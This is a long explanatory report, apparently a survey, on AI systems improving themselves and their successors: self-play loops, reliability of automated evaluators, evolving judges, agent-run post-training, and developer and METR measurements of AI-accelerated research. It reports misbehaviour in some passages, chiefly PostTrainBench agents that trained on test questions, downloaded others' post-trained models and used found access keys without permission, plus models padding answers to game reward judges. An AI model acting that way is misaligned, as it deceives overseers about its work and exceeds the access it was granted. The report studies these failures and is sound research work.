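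Progress can also stall with a strict filter. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new tasks were getting into the training set. Loosening the filter did not help, because the proposer had largely run out of suitable new problems.

### How much outside signal a loop needs

Two theoretical arguments address whether such loops could improve indefinitely. Tom Schaul's position paper on "boundless Socratic learning" gives conditions under which a closed system could master any ability. In Chen, Wang and Qu's summary, the system needs informative feedback that is aligned with the goal, broad enough experience, and enough capacity. Pu and colleagues' solver without a filter fails the feedback condition, and their exhausted proposer fails the experience condition. Lin's runs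 suggest that, in practice, the system also needs a sound training method, because a poor one can ruin a model even when the feedback is accurate.

Hector Zenil (2026) is more pessimistic. He argues that if the share of outside information in training shrinks towards zero, the model's output loses variety and its errors grow. A fixed stock of human data is not enough to prevent this, because its share shrinks as the model adds its own data. If a loop starts with 10,000 human examples and adds 10,000 of its own each round, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, and eventually to almost nothing. A loop that always takes one example in ten from outside does not meet Zenil's condition for decline. He also suggests that combining language models with methods that build explicit symbolic models of the world could avoid the decline.

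The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Schaul describes what a closed system could do if its feedback stayed aligned, and Zenil gives a reason to doubt that the feedback would stay aligned without outside correction. Much therefore depends on what counts as outside correction. A Python interpreter adds no human data, but the results of running code in it don't depend on the model's own judgment. Chen, Wang and Qu count both new data and contact with an environment as outside grounding.

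The usual reply to the pessimists is that nobody has to run a completely closed loop. Yu and colleagues tested a mixed one called R-Few. They report that Absolute Zero and R-Zero often level off quickly or get worse, because the model reinforces its own biases and drifts towards familiar questions. R-Few shows the proposer up to five outside examples before it writes a question, and the solver trains on a mixture of outside and self-made questions of medium difficulty. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3:

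| System | Outside material used in this stage | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

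Systems with some human-made material did better than R-Zero, but the table doesn't show that the material accounts for the whole difference. R-Few also changes how the solver's questions are chosen, and the figures for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from another group's report. The two R-Few rows are easier to compare because they use the same method. Using five times as many examples added 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

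Chen, Wang and Qu find that nobody has measured the minimum amount of outside material a loop needs to keep improving, and they list this first among the field's open problems. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that there may be no single minimum. With a twentieth of General-Reasoner's data, the larger R-Few model scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner, while the smaller one scored 3.6 points lower.

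## Deciding which changes to keep

An improvement operator that proposes excellent changes will still fail to improve the system if it can't tell them apart from bad ones. Liu and colleagues point out that an operator can misjudge a change because its feedback may be unreliable or because its criteria may differ from what people want. More testing helps with unreliable feedback but not with wrong criteria, because every extra test repeats the same mistake.

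### From proof checkers to the model's own confidence

Chen, Wang and Qu rank automatic evaluators from the most to the least reliable:

| Evaluator | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checkers, type systems | Whether the proved statement is the one people wanted |
| Running the work | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Cases the tests don't cover, and solutions fitted to the tests |
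| Learned judge | Reward models, a language model asked to grade | Errors the judge can't recognise, and its own biases |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement among its answers | Mistakes the model makes confidently or repeatedly |

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false one. But it can accept a proof of the wrong property. If a programmer asks only for proof that a sorting program's output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. Tests are easier to write but cover only some cases. Learned judges can grade almost anything. Early work found that they agreed with people about 80% of the time, but also that they favour longer answers, answers in certain positions, and their own output. The model's own confidence takes almost no compute to measure and is the easiest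 signal to game.

Checks that work on a wider range of tasks are therefore less reliable. For example, a model can rate its own letter of complaint, which a proof checker cannot assess.

Chen, Wang and Qu find that the loops with the strongest demonstrated results tend to use the evaluators near the top. They call this "a qualitative pattern", not a measured law. For example, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better programs and score each one automatically, have produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for training AI. The evaluator may not explain the whole difference, because proof checkers and tests exist mainly for mathematics and code, where language models are also strong. Pu and colleagues' self-play experiment is better evidence that the check itself matters, because accuracy collapsed when they removed the filter and left the rest of the loop unchanged.

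Evaluators also differ in whether they score the result or the steps that led to it. Checking only the final answer is easy but lets through lucky guesses, as in STaR. Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that scoring each step gave better results, but people had to label the steps, which took a lot of effort.

### How many bad changes get through

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes to itself, of which 100 would help. Its test accepts 90% of the helpful changes and 10% of the unhelpful ones. The agent keeps 90 helpful changes and 90 unhelpful ones, so half of what it keeps is useless or harmful, even though the test is right nine times out of ten.

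More generally, the unhelpful share of the accepted changes is

(1 − *p*)*b* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the share of proposals that help, *a* is the share of helpful proposals the test accepts, and *b* is the share of unhelpful ones it accepts. When most proposals are unhelpful, *b* matters far more than *a*. If false acceptance falls from 10% to 1%, the agent keeps only 9 unhelpful changes alongside the 90 helpful ones, or about 9%. If the test instead accepts every helpful change but still lets through 10% of the others, the unhelpful share only falls to 47%.

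A test that works well early on can also become inadequate as easy improvements run out. If only one proposal in 100 helps, the stricter test accepts about ten unhelpful changes for every nine helpful ones, and the system builds its next proposals on all of them.

Choosing the best of many candidates introduces a different error. Suppose an operator creates 100 versions of an agent that would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. If each version attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will typically score about 66%. If the operator keeps that version, it will record a gain of 16 percentage points even though nothing has improved, and the score will probably fall back to about 50% on new tasks.

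*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reduces this error by ranking agents on a cautious estimate of their success rate. Given the results so far, the true rate has a 95% chance of being higher than this estimate. An agent that passes 8 tests out of 10 gets 0.53, while one that passes 70 out of 100 gets 0.62, so the better-tested agent ranks higher despite its lower pass rate. This ranking doesn't remove the effect of luck when every candidate has taken the same number of tests, so the paper's final results come from tasks not used in the search.

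### When the score rises but quality doesn't

Testing on new tasks can correct for luck, but not for a judge that rewards the wrong things. A *reward model* is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues studied what happens when training keeps raising such a score. According to Chen, Wang and Qu's summary, true quality rises at first and then falls.

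For example, a judge may favour long answers. At first, the model raises its score by adding missing steps, which also improves its answers. Once the steps are complete, it can still raise its score by padding. The score doesn't show when padding starts, so someone has to measure quality in another way.

Iacob and colleagues ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer stopped being useful for evaluating an agent that writes research papers. When they used the same reviewer throughout, the agent eventually got all 75 of its test papers accepted. On human papers, that reviewer matched the real accept-or-reject decisions only about 78% of the time. A reviewer that accepts everything also can't help the search choose between versions of the agent. The experiment doesn't show that the papers got worse, because no people reviewed them.

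Similar problems can arise within a single task. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had a model revise its solutions using critiques from a copy of itself. The copy gave higher scores with each round, but the share of correct solutions hardly changed.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model that grades its own answers can reinforce its mistakes. The paper studies training that, like R-Zero, treats the model's most common answer as correct.

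Suppose the right answer is 14, and in ten attempts the model answers 12 seven times, 14 twice and 15 once. Because it rewards only the most common answer, it rewards the seven 12s and not the two 14s, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If the model were less sure and answered 12 four times, 14 three times and something else three times, only seven rewards would be wrong. When the most common answer is right, every reward is correct. The method therefore works best when the model is confident and right, and does the most damage when that confidence is misplaced. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its share of the attempts reduces the error in this example, but still gives 12 a higher reward than 14.

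Tan and colleagues also trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and added errors to the rewards. With the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because a false reward trains the model towards a wrong answer, while a missing reward only weakens its training towards a right one. In ordinary self-rewarding runs, the errors built up and increasingly took the form of false rewards.

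One remedy is to pool the answers of several different models, which are less likely to make the same mistakes. This improved results by 6.2% over the best single-model self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with real answers. It probably works less well when the models were trained on similar data, since they may agree on a wrong answer.

### The Mirror Loop study

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested what happens when a model keeps criticising its own work without outside information. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) worked on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half of the sequences, the model received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a factual check.

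DeVilling's main measure, *informational change*, is the edit distance between one answer and the next, adjusted for length. Without the check, it fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With the check, informational change was 28% higher in round four than in round two.

The study's evidence is too weak to show that one outside check can make a circling loop improve, as Chen, Wang and Qu claim. Edit distance measures how much the wording changed, not whether the answer got better, and a model that has found the right answer should stop changing it. The instructions also told the models to improve their answers without adding new information, which would limit the changes in any case. The more useful result is that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or fell slightly without the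 check, so finding the right answers doesn't explain why the models settled down. With the check, the reported rebound is in how much the wording changed, so it doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

### Improving the evaluator along with the system

A fixed evaluator can stop being useful as the system improves, and for tasks such as writing papers there may be no good test to start with. One response is to improve the evaluator as well. This risks circularity, because a system that decides what counts as a better evaluator may choose one that is easier to score well on.

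Wu and Raghunathan avoid this by using reference solutions. A model often can't find the flaw in its own solution, but finds it much more easily when it has a correct one to compare with. *Self-trained verification* therefore applies the on-policy self-distillation described earlier to critiques. The teacher writes critiques with access to the reference solution, and the student learns to write similar ones without it.

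They tested this with Qwen3 8B on science problems that the model had failed on every earlier attempt. It solved 1.5% of them with no verifier, 2.1% with an untrained verifier, and 21.0% with the trained verifier. On hard mathematics problems, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 20.6% to 27.4%. Training the verifier only to label solutions right or wrong helped much less, probably because a label doesn't identify what to fix.

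The trained verifier also helped the model learn. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with the verifier's critiques. Its accuracy on the first attempt, before any critique, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems. More ordinary training did not improve it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to check its own answers made it about as good at producing answers as training it to produce them.

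Wu and Raghunathan's method is not circular, because the reference solutions come from outside the loop. It therefore needs problems that someone has already solved, so a company could not apply it directly to unanswered research questions. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether it works for larger models, code or open-ended reasoning.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the evaluator during the search itself. It grows a tree of edited agents, like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but each version contains both an agent that does the work and an evaluator, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer. The search runs in stages:

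1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole stage and scores all the writers.
2. The search also creates new evaluators and scores them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with human decisions or other known answers.
3. At the end of the stage, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate on the anchor takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
4. If the evaluator changes, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, so that it never compares writers by two different standards.

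On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting coding agent solved 82.1% of the tasks held out of the search, while an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator solved 75.0%, a difference of only two tasks out of 28. The difference in paper writing was larger. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of papers from the best new writer and 21.8% from the writer developed with a fixed evaluator. One reviewer came from the same run as the new writer, but the other three also accepted more of the new writer's papers.

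The anchor keeps the process from becoming circular only to the extent that its labels are good. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one limits them to the kind of quality its labels capture. They also show that if each evaluator's estimated score is within *η* of its true score, a replacement can be worse than its predecessor by up to 2*η*. With an error of 4 points, which is realistic for 100 labelled papers, the new evaluator could be up to 8 points worse. The search also compares many evaluators on the same anchor, so the winner may have scored highest partly by luck.

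A reviewer developed with a fixed evaluator accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, so Iacob and colleagues tried to go beyond the anchor. Each time they replaced the reviewer, they collected the AI papers that the old one had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates, about 30%, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the best reviewer before this step.

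Equal acceptance rates are a sensible target only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The reward also does not depend on whether a paper deserved to be accepted, so if the AI writers become good enough, it will penalise reviewers for recognising that.

### Goals that no test captures

An AI system that does research has to choose which ideas are worth testing before it has any results. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this. They took 1,099 machine-learning papers submitted to ICLR and used a model to extract each one's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. They labeled 641 of these proposals sound and 458 unsound, based on the original reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve models then judged whether each plan could properly test its hypothesis.

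With an ordinary prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals and 91.8% of the sound ones. When a stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal under the stricter prompt.

According to the formula for accepted changes, neither prompt would much reduce the share of unsound ideas among those a research system tests. If 10% of the system's ideas were sound, 90% of those it tested without a filter would be unsound, compared with 88% with the ordinary prompt and 83% with the stricter one. The stricter prompt would save a lot of computing time because the system would test fewer ideas, but only a slightly larger share of them would be sound.

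The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so Ho and colleagues asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. The models can detect obvious problems. When Ho and colleagues replaced the experiments in 100 sound proposals with ones that clearly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Newer models may do better, and the study doesn't establish how well people would do the same task.

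Even a perfect judge of proposals would not decide which questions to ask. Chen, Wang and Qu treat choosing the questions as a separate problem that comes before their ranking of evaluators, since every evaluator they rank needs a target. They use the term *frame lock-in* for a loop that keeps making gains towards a goal that no longer matters. For example, the coding agent in the online shop could spend months speeding up a checkout page that the shop plans to remove, and every test would show progress.

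Frame lock-in doesn't show up in the figures a loop tracks, because all of them depend on the goal. Other failures usually do, as when output becomes less varied during a collapse in self-training. The evidence for frame lock-in is still scattered. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study in which records of past failures helped research agents progress faster but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach.

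Some systems can detect when a measure no longer reflects the goal. During a run, A-Evolve-Training, covered in the next section, found that its development score had stopped matching its results on an outside benchmark, and changed its search in response. But people had chosen that benchmark, and the system could not assess whether it was still worth optimising.

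## AI systems that help build their successors

An improvement operator can also produce a *successor model*, a newly trained model that replaces the old one, or a cheaper way to train such a model. Good's argument about machines that design better machines concerns this kind of change. Each round is slow. A large training run can use thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas a coding agent can test an edit to its own files in minutes.

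### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, doesn't train models. It searches for better programs, and some of the programs it finds help to run Google's data centres and train its Gemini models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AlphaEvolve*. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. The system then repeats these steps:

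1. Pick a program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. Show them to Gemini models, with their scores, and ask for an edit.
3. Run the edited program and score it, starting with cheap tests that weed out failures.
4. Add promising versions to the database, which keeps a varied set instead of only the leader.

This resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, except that AlphaEvolve edits whatever program the engineer chose and leaves its own code alone.

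One program written by AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, assigns jobs to machines and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Another sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because the routine takes up about a twentieth of that time. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1%, and engineers would presumably find the easy ones first.

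Gemini helped reduce the cost of training Gemini, so this is a real case of AI improving the means of producing AI. Chen, Wang and Qu classify it as automated AI research, in which gains build up across systems rather than within one. But a 1% saving makes the next model only slightly cheaper, and there is no evidence that it makes the next round of AlphaEvolve noticeably better at finding savings.

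### Four rounds of training without a human researcher

*Post-training* turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions or solves a particular kind of problem. A research team normally spends weeks choosing data, launching training runs and deciding what to keep. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) gave this work to coding agents. The agents' task was to improve a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights at the logic puzzles in a public NVIDIA competition.

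People first wrote and checked a complete training setup. In each round, eight identical agents started from fresh copies of it. One reran the original setup to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data or the training schedule. They edited the code and data, launched the runs, and fixed whatever broke. Another agent then collected the results, checked the competition's public leaderboard, and wrote a summary in a fixed format. A meta agent used that summary to write the next round's search plan, under general rules that it couldn't edit.

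The search plan, which listed recommended settings and dead ends, changed from round to round, but a winning recipe never replaced the original setup. Shi and colleagues had tried the more obvious design, in which specialist agents for data, training and evaluation passed work to one another like a human team. It failed because unnoticed variations in one agent's half-finished work carried over to the next agent's, which made it hard to tell which change had caused a result.

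| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round three, the agents pushed the internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Much of the internal gain came from training harder on equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. When an agent gave these puzzles less weight, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score held up. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and told the next round's agents to look for changes that would help on the leaderboard, even if they lowered the internal score.

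Shi and colleagues call this discovery rather than optimisation, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That seems generous. The meta agent applied its instructions well, but people had anticipated the problem, and the fixed rules already required the agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human entry at 0.87. The agents checked the same leaderboard after every round, so part of the gain may come from fitting to it. Shi and colleagues have run the campaign only once, on one base model and one benchmark. They have since used the system on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but have no human results for comparison there. The trained model is better at solving puzzles, but that does not make it a better AI researcher, and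 the design does not put it in charge of the next round.

### PostTrainBench

PostTrainBench tests the same skill under tighter limits. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, and ten hours on a single H100 data-centre chip. It has to find data, choose a training method and submit a better model. When *PostTrainBench* (2026) appeared in March, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions of the models. An agent could still beat the developers on a single target, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did when it trained Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions.

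The latest scores, from the November paper *TrainExplorer* (2026), are higher. On one base model, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.48 and one using Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.77, while the official version scored 44.81. The gap of about 8 points between the better agent and the official version is much smaller than the 28-point gap in March, although the March figures average over several base models, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

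The agents' work in those ten hours is often mundane. *EvoMaster* (2026) records an attempt to improve Gemma 3 4B on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The agent read the scoring code, looked for usable multiple-choice data, and trained a first version. That version scored zero on 20 sample questions because it had learned to copy the prompt's instructions instead of answering. The agent then changed the format of the training examples and trained a new version, which scored 30.13%, with a standard error of 2.17 points. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the agent had mostly taught the model to answer in the right format.

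Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a model someone else had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. An operator that judged successors by benchmark score alone would have accepted the resulting models.

The comparison with official models is also uneven, because each side has an advantage. Developers use far more computing time than the agent's ten hours on one chip, but the agent tunes its model for one test at a time, while developers are building general assistants.

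Most of the recent progress comes from better harnesses, such as those that organise the search for data or make the agent follow fixed stages of planning, training and evaluation. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) instead trains the model itself. It generates post-training tasks in bulk so that a model can learn from its own attempts at them. If a model trained this way then post-trained its successor, and the successor was better at post-training, the loop would be recursive in the sense that A-Evolve-Training's is not.

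### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

These experiments are public and fairly small. Evidence about the largest models comes mainly from their developers, who choose what to publish.

Anthropic reported in its June essay that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures have risen since. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) cites a securities filing showing that code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

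Anthropic has also tried to measure research directly. In one regular test, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. In a larger experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

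Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, the result shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers.

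Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's broadest measure, an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude examined how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge then rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

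By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude grades its own contribution, so the index has the same weakness as any self-assessment. The scale may also explain part of the steep rise, because many tasks can cross from "collaborated" to "led" at about the same time even if Claude's role in each grows gradually.

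In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and were writing more code and running more experiments. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

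OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) describes how unevenly the agents perform. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing in a day. The agents can finish some jobs lasting several days, but they fail so many shorter tasks that they still need a lot of supervision.

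### Why more code is not as much more research

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code and not their quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out in 2025 that when code is easy to produce, people ask for a lot of code that wouldn't previously have been worth an engineer's time. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. Working code may also be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes by recent agents that pass SWE-bench's tests.

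Besides writing code, researchers choose questions, wait for experiments, and interpret the results. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own numbers and expects overall progress to lag behind them.

The extra code still has some value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eight times as much code implies that each Anthropic researcher is more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simplified version of the argument, a researcher's output is code raised to the power of one third, multiplied by everything else. Eight times the code then doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the sceptics deny that the new code is as good as the old.

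Surveys of researchers don't settle how much AI increases their productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and its coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. In METR's own survey from May, participants reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

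Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April, considers the literal meaning of the fourfold claim, which is that AI is as useful as making everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking, four times faster. Redwood judges that very unlikely, and guesses that a speedup of about fivefold would be enough to double the pace of AI progress. This gave the dispute a testable prediction, because a doubling should be visible in the models themselves.

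### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI R&D at Anthropic was accelerating between August and October 2026. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

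The published measurement uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

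These numbers are all imprecise. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Members of the METR team disagreed. Much of the evidence comes from tasks that a program or a model can grade, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic may also have underestimated its older models, which would make the recent gains look larger.

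Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still state its overall conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. Anyone can debate the doubling, because the benchmark index is public in outline. But the reasons for attributing the doubling to AI are redacted (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*), and so is the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders therefore have to take the claims that matter most for recursive self-improvement on trust.

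METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, but they do give it access to models and free usage. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, so it had an interest in looking both fast and safe. In August it had instead emphasized the limits of its speedup. Its public risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was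 low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning line.

The sceptics' case has weakened somewhat. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the public models alone can still be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace before or after it. The case for a steady acceleration depends on including unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had warned in January that existing evidence was insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and that the public depended almost entirely on what companies volunteered. METR's visit improved on that, but only at one company.

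*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly in public models too, and are becoming harder to measure. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests have begun to saturate, meaning they no longer register improvements.

### When gains compound

A doubled pace doesn't imply that the pace will double again. Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points to some measure of capability, and each later round adds 0.6 times as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, and the total approaches 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 without passing it. If each gain is instead 1.1 times the last, the total is about 159 after ten rounds and keeps growing without limit. The system improves in every round in both cases, but the ratio between one gain and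 the next determines whether the total has a limit.

Rounds can also get shorter or longer. To allow for that, a simple model follows capability over time:

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*ʳ

- *A* is the capability of the AI, as a positive number.
- *t* is time, so *dA*/*dt* is the speed at which capability rises.
- *k* is a positive constant that stands for everything else that affects the speed, such as staff and chips.
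- *r* is a number that sets how strongly present capability affects the speed of further improvement.

If *r* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research at all and capability rises in a straight line. The table starts from *A* = 1 with *k* = 1 per year and shows capability at three later times:

| Value of *r* | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
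| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 |

With *r* between 0 and 1, AI speeds up its own development, but each doubling of capability takes longer than the last. Capability still has no ceiling, unlike in the example with gains of 0.6. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and the formula gives an infinite value at a definite date, which for *r* = 1.5 in this example is two years from the start. Capability can't actually become infinite, so the model must break down before then, when chips, electricity or useful data run short.

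Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three stages. A more capable model supplies more research labour. This labour adds to the total research effort, though limited compute can reduce how much it adds. The effort then produces more capability, but less of it if the remaining ideas are harder to find. A weakness at any stage lowers *r*. Davidson thinks that METR's findings greatly strengthen the link from capability to labour but strengthen the other two links only a little. He therefore expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that an explosion will follow.

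That caution is justified, because METR's result is compatible with any of the three cases. If a company gives coding agents to its whole staff within a year, *k* takes a large, one-off rise, and progress speeds up and then continues at the new pace. For a while, this looks the same as *r* above 1. Telling them apart would require checking whether the pace still increased after the agents were in general use, with staff and compute growing no faster than before. Cotra's subtitle mentions superintelligence within a year, but as a "naive extrapolation" that holds if the acceleration compounds.

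### Bottlenecks

Speeding up part of a process helps less than one might expect. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest alone, a job that took 100 hours now takes 20 + 8 = 28, so the whole is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80% took no time at all, the job would still take 20 hours, and the speedup could never exceed five. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In general,

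speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets.

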